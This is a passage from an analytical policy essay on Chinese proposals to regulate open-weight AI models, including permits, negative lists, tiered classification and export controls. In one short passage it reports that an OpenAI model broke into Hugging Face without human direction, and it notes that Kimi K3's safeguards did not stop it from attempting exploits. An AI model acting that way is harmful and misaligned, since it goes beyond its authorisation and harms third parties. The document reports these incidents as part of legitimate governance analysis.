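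Version 2.0 also introduced reduced or no liability, "under certain conditions", for those who provide AI that is both free of charge and open-source. Zhou's essay does not list the conditions, and places the relief in the chapter on legal liability, after the chapters on permits and duties. The relief would therefore help developers after something had gone wrong, but would not excuse them from getting a permit. This is much narrower than the Scholars' Draft's exemption of free open-source AI from the whole law.

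*人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, an article on product liability for AI, argues against even this narrower relief, on the grounds that the law needs no separate open-source defence. It proposes adapting the general defences instead, for example by treating AI differently according to its risk level and requiring producers to keep observing their products after release. That would avoid disputes about what counts as open-source, but it is difficult for producers to observe a product when they cannot trace the copies.

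The drafters kept the permits and the registry in version 3.0. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, a summary by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, describes support for small and medium-sized firms through tax incentives, third-party evaluation and open-source incentives. It also describes a "safe harbour" for generative AI, a rule that shields companies from liability if they meet set conditions. Version 3.0 is therefore probably the unnamed proposal that MLex reported in April 2025, which also covered fair use in training open-source models.

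| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed activities | Permit before development or provision (Article 24) | Permit kept | Permit kept |
| Provision off the list | Filing within ten working days (Article 44) | Filing only above a user threshold | Registry kept |
| Support for open source | Encouragement of platforms and communities (Article 16) | Adds foundations, compliance guidelines and public purchasing | Adds incentives for smaller firms |
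| Liability | No special relief for open source | Conditional relief if free and open-source | Adds a safe harbour for generative AI |

The safe harbour may not help someone who only publishes weights. MLex describes it as protecting generative AI *service providers*, such as a chatbot operator whose system reproduces a copyrighted picture, from liability for infringement. The fair-use rule would help developers of open models earlier, by clarifying when they can train on other people's works. Neither measure concerns whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the summary of version 3.0 mentions no exemption from permits for open models.

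### Zhou Hui's 2024 article on open models

Four months after version 2.0, Zhou (2024) turned to open models specifically in *Legal Governance of Open-Source Artificial Intelligence Models*. The paper starts from the commercial value of open source, which pools resources and lets developers work together, but it also identifies risks. Zhou argues that the law should first define open-source models and decide how to classify them, then weigh their benefits and dangers.

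Zhou recommends that China support the orderly development of open source, clarify risk-management duties, get the parties involved to work together, draw up a negative list, and promote an international open-source AI alliance. In the abstract, Zhou calls for classifying models but specifies no grades, thresholds or listed capabilities.

The article still clarifies how Zhou sees the list. A reader of the Model Law might suppose that its drafters had closed commercial services in mind and caught open models by accident. Here Zhou recommends a negative list in an article devoted to open models, alongside measures to promote them. Zhou evidently regards the two as compatible: the list sets an outer limit, and the state encourages open source inside it. (Huang Li, who would withhold the most sensitive models, proposes a separate negative list.)

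The proposed alliance would address a weakness in any national permit. If China refused a permit for one model, people in China and abroad could still download a similar one published by a foreign developer. Article 2 of version 1.0 would extend the law to foreign activities that affect China's security or interests, and Article 59 would let the office restrict foreign developers whose AI harms either. These powers could deter companies that do business in China but would have little effect on others.

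### Objections to the permit system

Critics of version 1.0 focused on the missing list. Mingli Shi warned in DigiChina's forum that a long, broad or vague list could hold back the technology, and found no criteria for writing one. Article 23 does contain criteria, but they are too general for a company to tell whether its next model was likely to be listed. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that arranged the translation, also thought the balance between innovation and safety would depend on what regulators put on the list.

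Zhou Hui again argues that a list is more predictable than unclear grades. Wang Jun, another of the drafters, argued similarly in 2023 that "clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment". This argument is convincing only once a precise list exists. Until then, a company has little more guidance than under the Scholars' Draft, because both texts borrow their criteria from the Data Security Law. Once the list is published, a company can check it before investing in a model instead of waiting for a notice from the regulator. The pace of AI development would probably require frequent revisions, which would erode that advantage.

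The objection about delay and expense is harder to answer. If a company improved a listed model four times a year and each change altered the risk, it could spend up to 220 days a year waiting for decisions. Article 25's requirements for specialist staff and management systems would also burden a start-up more than an established firm. Zhou replies that permits would apply only to key risks, and that lighter treatment elsewhere would reduce the overall burden. Version 2.0's user threshold supports this reply for ordinary models, but it does not help a small developer whose model is on the list.

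Some of the drafters acknowledge the trade-off. Several co-authors of version 3.0, including Zhu Yue, also co-wrote the study by Wang and colleagues, which describes the Model Law as centralised and precautionary. They credit the Scholars' Draft with avoiding "restrictive entry barriers" and reducing the early burden on developers. For open weights, however, requiring a permit early lets the regulator decide before copies spread.

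Critics also doubted that one office could end the rivalry between regulators, which Chinese writers call "nine dragons governing the water". Shi pointed to privacy law, where several agencies still share supervision even though the statute gives the Cyberspace Administration a coordinating role. Shi argued that a new AI office would need its own investigative and enforcement powers, and that the law would have to limit the powers of existing agencies. Hunter Dorwart, then a lawyer at Bird & Bird, expected overlapping filings and security assessments to complicate compliance for international companies.

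Chinese industry supports the complaint. In the Beihang collection, Cheng Ying, one of the drafters of the Scholars' Draft, reports that companies generally struggle to tell where the assessment of large models ends and ethics review begins. Cheng wants an AI law to create a single system for both.

Zhou answers that, to prevent duplicate supervision, the Model Law names one lead authority and sets out its responsibilities. Version 1.0 gives the office powers to investigate, order corrections and issue fines, but it leaves the existing procedures in place. Articles 39 and 40 require safety assessments and ethics reviews under other national rules, and Article 52 adds a security review for activities that may affect national security. Article 53 requires the office to set clear time limits for applications, but no article combines the procedures or lets one approval replace another. The developer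 of a listed open model could therefore obtain its permit within 55 days and still have to wait for a national security review before publishing the weights.

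## The case for keeping most open release free

Zhu Yue of Tongji University co-wrote version 3.0 of the Model Law, which keeps the permits. In October 2025 Zhu also led the *Science* article "China's emerging regulation toward an open future for AI", which praises the Chinese system for letting developers publish models without a filing. The two positions are compatible if the negative list stays short. Other Chinese scholars give openness a higher priority and would add stricter grades sparingly, or only after conditions change. Some argue from industrial strategy, while others doubt that open models add any risk.

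### Results of the current exemptions

According to Xinhua, Zhu and colleagues divide China's AI regulation into six pillars and conclude that it has encouraged open-source innovation while keeping safety risks under control. The filing exemption also covers models used solely for academic work. For products that reach the public, Internet Courts hear disputes over new technologies, and companies can release products in stages, as carmakers do when they test driverless cars on the road before a full launch.

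China's lead in very large open models fits the claim about innovation, but the exemption alone cannot explain it. As Cheung and Wang point out, the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights either, yet US organisations have released far fewer models of that size. Commercial motives probably matter more. Li Zixuan of Zhipu said the company had to be open to enter the American market, because customers there would not accept a Chinese company's API.

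The claim about safety is harder to support. Nobody can trace most copies of an open model, so a lack of reported disasters is weak evidence that misuse is rare. The models available when Zhu and colleagues wrote are also a poor guide to the risks of the more capable ones released since.

Zhu and colleagues accept limits. Xinhua's summary mentions mandatory ethics review for some high-risk AI activities and stricter governance of AI use in research. Zhu's team also calls for national institutions and international governance that can enforce standards against recklessness and misuse as frontier AI advances. They argue that such institutions require deep global cooperation, which in turn requires openness. This is a political judgement, and it does not settle how much a developer should publish, since governments could exchange safety methods and test results for models whose weights stay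 private.

Regulators could also apply the staged approach to open models until their weights are published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights eleven days later. For the strongest models, a regulator could ask for a longer interval and use it to look for dangerous behaviour while the developer can still switch the model off. The comparison with driverless cars fails after the weights are published, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model the way a carmaker can take its cars off the road.

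The research exemption has a different weakness, which is that it never ends for a laboratory that only publishes weights. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) examines how companies might exploit a similar exemption in the EU's AI Act. A company could develop a model as research, hire scarce talent and outlast its competitors, then commercialise the work once it could easily afford to comply. The Chinese exemption is harder to exploit this way because it ends once the company offers the public a service.

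### Weights as public infrastructure

Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Lei begin their June 2026 article, *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights*, by distinguishing source code from model weights. Source code consists of logical instructions with determinate results, while weights represent a probability distribution. Zhang and Xu think this fundamental difference makes rules and licences written for code a poor fit for weights.

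Open-source licences rely on copyright in source code, which the law can treat as an author's work because a programmer writes it. A computer calculates model weights during training, so a court might decide that they have no author and therefore no copyright. A licence for the weights would then work only as a contract, and it might not bind someone who got the file from a third party.

Liao Huijiao, a doctoral researcher at Tongji, suggests another legal basis in *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数* (2026). Liao describes parameters as a "carrier of machine knowledge" that a company produces through heavy investment and machine training, and proposes protecting them as a separate kind of property. This protection would give developers a firmer claim against people who copy a closed model. It would help less with open models, because their developers have already given the public permission to copy them.

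Zhang Huibin and Xu's case for openness is largely strategic. They argue that open weights spread the Chinese technical ecosystem, help offset restrictions on computing power and speed up the adaptation of Chinese chips. They also argue, in the passages that Cheung and Wang quote, that US law treats weights uploaded to Hugging Face as published, so American regulators would struggle to block the spread of Chinese models.

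Their argument about sovereignty compares three ways for a bank or ministry to obtain a model:

| Source of the model | Data can stay in China | China can oversee it | Supplier can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign closed model | No | No | Yes |
| Domestic closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights run on the user's own machines | Yes | Yes | No |

The comparison supports giving Chinese institutions their own copies of the weights, but it does not show that everyone else needs a copy. Alibaba could deliver weights to a bank under a confidential contract, and the bank could run them offline without the risk of losing access. Sovereignty is therefore a good reason to oppose offering all the best models only through an API, but a weaker reason to oppose limits on worldwide publication.

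Zhang Huibin and Xu make a separate argument for publishing abroad. They describe open weights as a "digital public good" and expect countries that adopt them to accept the accompanying technical standards and governance norms, an approach they call "using technology to carry rules". There is better evidence that countries adopt the models than that they accept the rules. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, but this does not show that Singapore adopted Chinese rules. Permissive licences also let users change the model and remove whatever norms its developer built in.

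Zhang Huibin and Xu propose turning open weights into infrastructure that everyone can use, through legal rules, technical facilities and community governance. But the comparison with infrastructure can also support strict regulation. Power grids and railways are open to the public, and their operators have strict safety duties because so many people depend on them. Zhang Huibin and Xu also want the technology to remain controllable. Cheung and Wang cite two pages of the article in support of tiered and classified regulation, but they do not list the grades or say which models would belong in the highest one.

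### Whether openness adds risk

*Open-Source AI: The Value and Future of Cooperation* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, July 2025) offers a broader defence of openness. The report has authors from three universities and Alibaba's research institute, and two Shanghai government departments guided the work. It defines open-source AI as the public release of components such as software, tools, models and datasets for others to use or develop further. A government could support much of this while restricting the weights of a few models.

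Jia and colleagues accept that competition has value but deny that it is the only way to advance AI. They concluded from DeepSeek's models that developers with limited resources can build high-performing models. They also argue that progress depends on mathematical knowledge, model architecture and the fit between hardware and software, as well as on spending. They add that AI benefits society only when people outside the laboratory use it. Cooperation helps both to advance the technology and to spread its use.

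They want to move from a "Nash equilibrium", in which each party makes the best choice for itself given what the others do, to a "Kantian equilibrium", in which each party acts as it would want everyone to act. Companies that share models and improvements can plausibly move in this direction because they gain from each other's work. But the idea offers no protection against someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital's computers, because that person has no interest in cooperating and needs nothing more from the developer.

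On safety, the report lists measures that the Chinese open-source community already uses, including ethics initiatives, rules of conduct, checks on model content and third-party safety tests. One of its five action proposals concerns safety directly. It would treat AI safety as a public good, rely on self-governance and cooperation, and manage risks as people put models to use. It also mentions the challenges of opening frontier models and the need to close gaps in safety capability. The other proposals call for:

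- research and publicity that promote the open-source spirit;
- governance reforms that follow the way the technology and industry develop;
- training for people who understand both AI and a particular industry;
- institutions that reward cooperation.

None of the five sets a grade or a threshold, or describes a result that should stop a release.

Managing risks during use works well for problems that a developer can correct in the next version, such as poor advice or biased answers. It works much less well for a model that can help build a weapon, because there may be no warning before the first serious misuse.

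The report's most useful evidence is a survey of 1,136 participants in China's open-source AI community, conducted from 14 to 19 July 2025. The researchers recruited them through the home page and developer groups of ModelScope, China's largest site for sharing models. Alibaba founded the site in 2022 with a committee of the China Computer Federation (ModelScope, 2026, *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索*). Because of how they were recruited, the respondents were likely to favour open source, and 70% said they had joined the community because they believed AI should be open.

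Even so, respondents had doubts about safety. While 61% thought that open source sometimes or greatly improved safety, each of the other five benefits in the survey received more than 70%. Respondents cited better control of safety risks more often as a reason for choosing a closed model (43%) than an open one (32%). Unknown safety risks were also the most common obstacle to adopting open-source AI, at 37%, compared with 23% for compliance problems. The survey measured opinion rather than actual danger, but its respondents had good reason to defend open models.

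The survey also casts some doubt on the claim that regulation is what holds open source back. If users worry more about unknown risks than about compliance, a credible safety test could encourage adoption. But a slow or unpredictable permit process would still discourage developers, and the survey did not separate their answers from those of other participants.

ModelScope's growth shows the limits of community checks. The site had more than 70,000 models in July 2025 and more than 170,000 by April 2026, an increase of roughly 370 a day. Staff could not examine each one in depth for dangerous capabilities, but they could concentrate on the few that are new and unusually capable. This is one practical argument for grading models by capability, even under self-governance.

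Three of the report's drafters later took a stronger position. In *人工智能开源的价值、风险与生态治理研究*, Fu, Jia and Peng (2026) argue that open-source AI has not produced "incremental risk", meaning risk beyond what would exist without it. They therefore oppose treating open-source AI as a separate, fixed object of regulation, and prefer a flexible framework that balances interests, prevents risks and shares governance among the seven main types of participant they identify.

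Incremental risk is a sensible test, because it would be pointless to restrict a model that gives people nothing they can't already get. But the result depends on what the new model is compared with. Suppose the best open model can complete 50% of the steps in a dangerous task and each new release adds five percentage points. A regulator who always compared a new model with the previous one would never find a reason to act, even though open models could complete 80% of the steps after six releases.

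Comparing an open model with closed ones can also understate its risk. A US company may already offer a stronger model, but the company keeps the controls that come with hosted access. An open model with the same abilities would add risk because it would lack those controls.

A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang another reason to think that publication changes little: most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and the United States, which has the power, already has stronger models. Computing power is a real constraint. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, published in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill about 1.2 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But a criminal group could briefly rent a few servers, and some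 attacks do not need large scale. Developers can also train smaller models on the output of larger ones, so the barrier is likely to fall.

Other Chinese academics argue that openness does add risk. *Ethical Governance Challenges of Open Source Models for Disruptive Technologies* examines AI and synthetic biology and concludes that open release amplifies the dangers these technologies already carry. It cites knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among many contributors. It also describes open source as valuable for spreading knowledge, and proposes graded governance that changes with the risk. Neither this article nor the one by Fu and colleagues settles whether openness adds risk, which requires testing what people can do with and without a particular model.

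### Incentives first, with stricter rules in reserve

In a 2026 article in *China Soft Science*, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolue, both of Tongji University, argue that the right policy depends on the balance of interests at home and on conditions abroad, both of which are changing quickly. They call their account a "pendulum model", and they do not claim that open release will always be safe enough to leave alone.

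The model draws on two theories of politics. Interest-group pluralism explains policy as the result of competition among many groups, which here could include developers, users and security agencies. In punctuated equilibrium theory, policy usually stays stable for long periods and then changes abruptly. Together they suggest that support for open source could last for years and end suddenly after a shock.

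Liao and Zhang Taolue recommend that China rely mainly on incentives for now, while keeping risks controllable. They say it should correct and combine its existing incentives for open source, build an early-warning system that tracks several kinds of risk, and design in advance a regulatory framework with different rules for different categories. The framework would leave room for stricter rules if the balance shifted toward risk.

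They support this advice by comparing the US with the EU. In their view, US policy has followed the model and balanced the competing interests, while the EU regulated too strictly, missed its best period for technological progress and fell further behind. This comparison is the weakest part of their case, because the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, when American and Chinese developers were already ahead. The duties cannot have caused that earlier gap, although companies may have held back in anticipation of them.

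European law is also more lenient toward open source than the comparison implies. As *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) explains, the Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, in addition to its partial relief for open general-purpose models without systemic risk. The EU already applies a classification framework of the kind that Liao and Zhang Taolue would keep in reserve. Its experience may show that such a framework is burdensome, but a comparison of two cases that differ in so many other ways cannot prove it.

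Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, also find that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles, but for a different reason. They argue that since 2017 the balance between growth and control has shifted with China's view of its own technological capabilities and economic position. If they are right, a change in official confidence could bring stricter rules even if open models were no more dangerous than before.

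This possibility strengthens the case for preparing the framework early. Officials who write rules right after an incident have little time to define terms or consult developers, and may restrict far more models than necessary. The drawback is that a company planning a model for next year would not know whether the strict rules would apply by then. Publishing the conditions for changing the policy would reduce that uncertainty.

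The early-warning system is harder to design for open weights than for a chatbot. Downloads, derivative models and reports of misuse become visible only after release, which is too late for a warning about that model. To warn in time, the system would need test results from unpublished models. Regulators could ask the few companies training the most capable models to share those results without requiring them to wait for approval. This duty would leave developers free to publish and give officials a basis for deciding when to restrict publication.

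### Possible triggers for stricter grades

A serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could plausibly lead Beijing to tighten control of open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* suggests that improvements in models' coding and ability to act autonomously could eventually persuade it to do so. The article cites a US–UK government analysis that found leading Chinese models significantly behind the top US models in offensive cyber capabilities. The analysis also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

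These findings only partly support Fu and colleagues. A well-funded attacker with access to a leading US model might gain little from Kimi K3, but someone US companies would block could gain much more. Since users can remove an open model's safeguards, a cyber trigger should depend on what the model can do after a determined user has modified it.

Chinese developers might instead face limits because their models become too valuable to give away. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* argues that closing frontier models could make strategic sense if China overtook the United States. It also notes that official promises to share open-source AI need not cover frontier models, because speakers around the World AI Conference also used "open-source AI" to refer to tools, datasets and research experience.

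That point may be close by the assessment of Meinhardt and colleagues, who write that Chinese models seem to have caught up with their global counterparts in advanced capabilities and adoption, or even pulled ahead. The cyber analysis suggests otherwise, so whether the point is close depends on which capability officials care about. The strategic trigger would also grade models differently. It would restrict an excellent but harmless model to protect a commercial lead, and might leave a smaller, more dangerous one unrestricted because competitors already had something better.

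Neither consideration had ended open release as of summer 2026. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) reported growing speculation in July that regulators would stop it over safety concerns, but Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI at the conference in Shanghai. According to Lv's *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (2026), DeepSeek launched the official version of its open model V4 Pro on 13 August, and Alibaba published the Qwen3.8 weights the same day. These events show that the leadership favoured open release at the time, but they are not evidence that the models were safe.

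Regulators could apply a trigger consistently if it specified a capability, the test that measures it and the result that moves a model into a stricter grade. The trigger would also need higher-ranking legislation in place beforehand. Without that legislation, ministries could not make a developer wait for approval, even if the early-warning system found the model dangerous the week before its release.

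## The case for withholding the most sensitive models

Some Chinese scholars would restrict the top tier now instead of waiting for a trigger. In May 2026 Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that core technology bearing on national security should not, as a rule, be open-sourced. In an article published that year, Huang Li proposed banning developers from releasing the weights of any model that could help people make certain weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Chen sorts technology mainly by its importance to the country and Huang by the harm it could do, so they would often withhold different models.

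### Chen Bing's three tiers

Chen presented the scheme at a roundtable convened by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court. As Cheung and Wang report it, the scheme has three tiers:

- Basic and general-purpose open-source technology would go through a filing procedure.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face substantive export controls and need a security assessment.
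- Core technology bearing on national security would in principle stay closed, or developers could open it only to a limited extent and within a strictly controlled scope.

The tiers resemble the Data Security Law's division of data into ordinary, important and core. Cheung and Wang report no definition of "strategic", "frontier" or "core", and no threshold of compute or capability. The labels also overlap, since a leading language model is both general-purpose and at the frontier. Its developer could reasonably place it in the lowest tier and a regulator in the middle one.

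Even the lowest tier would be stricter than the current rules, which generally let a developer publish weights without filing anything. How much stricter would depend on when developers had to file. A short notice after release would be little work for a university laboratory, but a filing that had to be complete before release, like the one for public chatbots, could delay thousands of harmless models.

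The middle tier has a different problem, which is that export controls are hard to apply to openly published weights. These controls normally cover a transfer from a known seller to a known buyer, so the authorities can approve one buyer and refuse another. A developer who uploads weights to a public site makes them available in every country at once and cannot name the recipients, so officials would have to approve or refuse publication as a whole. They could instead allow release on a site open only to users in China, but one of those users could copy the file to a foreign site within hours.

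In the top tier, a "strictly controlled scope" could mean that a few ministries, banks or laboratories receive the weights and must keep them confidential. Such a model would not have open weights in the usual sense.

Chen's tiers cover technology as well as models. Zhejiang Online's *全球开源领军者的"中国之约"* (2026) reports that Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026 that the team publishes new model structures and training methods as soon as possible so that others can test and improve them. Under Chen's scheme, a paper describing an important new training method might need a security assessment even if no model was released with it.

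The roundtable gave Chen a prominent audience, but the proposal is Chen's own and the court has not adopted it. The court's September opinion on AI disputes is more favourable to open source. According to Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则* (2026), judges deciding whether an open-source developer is liable should consider the type of licence, its restrictions, the developer's safety measures and how much it disclosed. Developers who give away code modules and publicly explain the modules' functions and risks may escape liability when someone else uses them to infringe. The opinion gives developers a reason to test their work and disclose the risks, but it was unlikely to include a ban on publication because it guides judges in disputes that mostly arise after release.

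### Gu Lingyun on sovereignty and lost oversight

Gu Lingyun of Peking University's School of Intelligence Science and Technology, speaking at the same roundtable, saw value in open weights, describing them as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". But Gu shared the concern that, after publication, neither the developer nor the regulator can recall the weights or see where they go.

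The remark about sovereignty resembles Zhang Huibin and Xu's argument that only possession of the weights protects a user from being cut off. Cheung and Wang extend the argument to the armed forces, which need the weights to run a model offline and to test and adapt it on classified data.

Gu's two points favour something like Chen's controlled scope. Ministries would have their own copies, and the authorities could track twenty registered copies far more easily than a million downloads. The arrangement fails if a single holder leaks the weights. Chinese officials seem to have considered this danger. In July 2026, RANE (2026) described talks between officials and AI companies about restricting exports of advanced models, possibly including open ones. The officials said they could make it an offence under the 2015 National Security Law to steal or leak Chinese companies' proprietary model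 technology. Such a penalty might deter an employee from leaking the weights, but the authorities could not recover them after a leak.

The government had already acknowledged the loss of oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an updated version of China's official AI safety framework as the first authoritative discussion of risks from open weights. The framework warns that defects in a base model can spread to everything built on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". It proposes assessing how flaws spread, a remedy Carnegie considers unsatisfying. Such an assessment can find flaws before release, but it gives regulators no guidance on a model that has no flaws and is dangerous because it works well.

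Developers of open models admit the problem too. Liu Dayiheng leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, more than 460 of which have been released. At Wuzhen, Liu conceded that open models have safety weaknesses compared with closed ones, but doubted that limits on models could remove the source of the risk, and wanted more laws, industry standards and infrastructure as well as limits. Liu added that researchers around the world can attack an open model to find its weaknesses. They could not do this with a model in Chen's top tier unless they were included in the controlled scope.

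### Huang Li's negative list

Huang's article, *Uncertainty Risk Governance of Open Source Large Models*, appeared in *Science and Technology Management Research* and had support from a major project of the National Social Science Fund. Cheung and Wang present it as going further than general calls for tiered regulation. Huang wants the government to draw up a negative list for open-sourcing models that carry national security risks. Developers could not publish a model's weights if people could use them to work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

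The Model Law's negative list would require a permit even to develop a listed system. Huang's list, as Cheung and Wang describe it, covers only publishing weights. A company could still train a listed model and sell access to it through an API. Some Chinese companies already work this way for commercial reasons. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max without publishing the weights. A ban on publishing weights would hurt a company like Zhipu more, because it says that foreign customers would not accept its API.

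Because of the wording "could be used", the list would cover most modern models if read literally. Almost any capable language model can explain some chemistry or spot a simple programming error, but so can a textbook or an ordinary code checker. The list is workable only if it is limited to models that provide *material* help beyond what existing tools offer. That requirement is close to the incremental-risk test that Fu and colleagues use to argue against special rules for open source. The two sides may therefore disagree more about whether any model has yet met the test than about the principle.

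A ban is easiest to defend when nobody is sure whether a model meets the test for one, though this uncertainty supports a temporary hold better than a permanent ban. Suppose regulators see a one-in-fifty chance that a new model would give substantial help to someone making a weapon, and three months of testing would settle the question. Making the developer wait would delay a harmless model by three months in 49 cases out of 50, but in the remaining case it would prevent the release of dangerous weights that could not be recalled. The delay is justified if the possible harm is large enough. The argument is weaker if testing cannot settle the question, because the hold would then have no natural end.

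The two kinds of danger on Huang's list also deserve different treatment. Few people need a public model that can help with a biological or chemical weapon, and the researchers who study defences against such weapons could use one under supervision. But companies routinely look for vulnerabilities in their own software so they can fix them before attackers find them.

Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 shows how the cyber entry on Huang's list could deprive defenders of a useful tool. According to RANE, GLM-5.2 is almost as good at finding software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos, a model that the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using in June 2026. On almost any reading, the list would have kept GLM-5.2's weights private. But Hugging Face's security team relied on the model in July, when an OpenAI model broke into the site without human direction. According to Yuyuan Tantian's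 *模型开源，力破西方偏见* (2026), the team first tried commercial models to analyse more than 10,000 log entries from the attack, but kept running into obstacles. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis within hours.

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, tells the story to defend Chinese open models against American critics. One incident is also weak evidence of how often attackers use such models. Still, the incident shows a weakness in giving dangerous models only to approved defenders. Hugging Face is a foreign company, so a Chinese approval scheme might well have left it out. Its team also needed the model in an emergency and had no time to apply.

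Developers might avoid the list by removing the dangerous ability before release. Gao Xi said at Wuzhen that DeepSeek was studying ways to constrain the capabilities of open models. If this worked, a company could offer the complete version only through its API and publish a limited one. But the limit would have to still work after others trained the model further to restore the ability.

### Strategic importance and dangerous capability

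A model that excelled at designing processors but knew little about biology or computer security would help China get round American restrictions on advanced chips, so an official following Chen could class it as core technology and keep it closed. Huang's list would not cover it, so the developer could publish it at once.

A university might train a small model on specialist biological data. The model would need little computing power, score badly on general tests and give China no advantage over anyone. If it could still help someone make a biological weapon, Huang would bar its release, but Chen's scheme seems to treat it as basic technology that needs only a filing. Officials could move it to the top tier by treating anything dangerous as "core technology bearing on national security", and they might do so because Beijing's idea of security is very broad, as Cheung and Wang explain. The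 tier would then combine two criteria, which would make it harder for a developer to predict where a model would be placed.

The reason for withholding a model also affects which restrictions make sense. If the aim is to protect a Chinese advantage, export controls are suitable because they keep the weights from foreigners while letting companies and ministries in China have them. But they do little to prevent misuse, because a criminal in China could download a model released only there and use it against a Chinese hospital. Huang's ban would keep the weights from both foreigners and criminals in China.

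The two criteria also change differently over time. A model loses strategic value once foreign competitors have something better, and China could then release it with little strategic loss. The danger it poses, however, falls only when defences improve or when so many similar models are available that one more makes no difference.

Chen's criterion is also difficult to apply because strategic importance can be a reason to publish, as it is for Zhang Huibin and Xu. Cheung and Wang cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind. If Liang is right, China has few advances to hide from the United States and much to gain from developers elsewhere who improve its models. An official would have to decide for each model whether secrecy or wide use served the country better, and knowing that the model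 is strategic would not help. Huang's criterion is hard to apply too, but under it a dangerous result always counts against release.

The reasoning in Yuyuan Tantian's July commentary is closer to Huang's than to Chen's, though Cheung and Wang treat it as a popular version of Chen's scheme. The commentary argues that governance should first consider a model's capabilities and potential risks, not its country of origin. A person who works on AI policy told the account that developers could open basic capabilities fully and some frontier capabilities in a limited way, while high-risk capabilities would need access controls and safety evaluations. This sounds milder than a ban, but for high-risk capabilities it also amounts to keeping the weights private, because access controls cannot work on a file that anyone can download.

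According to the commentary, Western governments can justify almost any restriction, including export controls and permits, once they label a technology a security threat. The same criticism could be made of Chen's upper tiers, which would give Chinese officials similar freedom. Even if a withheld model were dangerous, a foreign government could reasonably suspect that China was protecting its industry. Separate lists for strategic and dangerous models would make that suspicion easier to answer, because officials would have to state which concern applied.

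Signs from the leadership fit both ways of sorting models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) described the July talks, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, as an effort to protect national security and keep control of cutting-edge technology. Those aims mostly match Chen's concern. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that ten days later, at the World AI Conference, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". Cheung and Wang conclude that Beijing is converging on tiers. The evidence is suggestive, but observers have predicted a clampdown since January 2025, and Tech Policy Press points out that open releases have continued.

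### Who would classify a model, and when

Neither proposal, as Cheung and Wang report it, names the body that would decide a model's tier. Who decides is an urgent question for Chen's scheme because its procedures could belong to different agencies. The Cyberspace Administration handles the existing filings, while the Ministry of Commerce handles export controls and convened the July talks. Someone would have to decide which procedure applied before either agency could begin. Huang would have the government write the list of dangerous abilities, but someone would still have to judge whether a particular model has them.

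Developers could classify their own models, as DeepSeek does under the policy it published on 3 December 2026. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an ethics committee of at least seven people oversees the policy. The members come from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. They know the model better than any official, but they work for the company that wants to release it. DeepSeek also commissioned an independent risk assessment of V4 Pro from Concordia AI, which published the results on 25 November, more than three months after the model's official launch. An assessment that late can inform the next release, but it cannot keep V4 Pro's weights private.

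Under either scheme, the decision has to come before the upload, but derivative models complicate the timing. Cheung and Wang cite a count of more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face for Qwen alone. A developer could publish a harmless model, and someone else could then train it on specialist data until it met Huang's criteria. Huang's ban might apply to the second upload, but a regulator would first have to notice it among all the others. Liu Dayiheng may have had a similar problem in mind when warning at Wuzhen that grading by capability can overlook a model's potential.

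Huang's list and Chen's tiers would also require different evidence. To apply Huang's list, examiners would need to measure how much a model helps with dangerous tasks, and The Wire China's commentary notes the lack of reliable ways to measure such abilities. To apply Chen's tiers, officials would need to compare Chinese technology with its foreign rivals and estimate what China would lose by sharing it. Some of that evidence would come from military or intelligence sources, so a developer might never see the reasons for a refusal.

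That would make an appeal difficult, and existing Chinese law gives companies limited help. Under the Export Control Law, a company that is refused a permit can ask for an administrative review, but the outcome is final, so the company cannot go to court. Security review decisions under the Data Security Law are also final. If Chen's middle tier borrowed these procedures, no judge would examine whether a model was strategic. Under Huang's scheme, a developer could probably not challenge the list itself, because Chinese courts do not hear direct challenges to generally applicable rules, but it might be able to contest the decision to apply the list to its model.

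Wrongly approving a dangerous model is harder to correct than wrongly restricting a safe one, because the developer has no reason to appeal and the people the model endangers may not know that anyone made a decision. An outside expert who knew about the approval could help only if the law let outsiders object and made the developer wait for a decision on the objection before uploading the weights.

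## Draft export controls on large models

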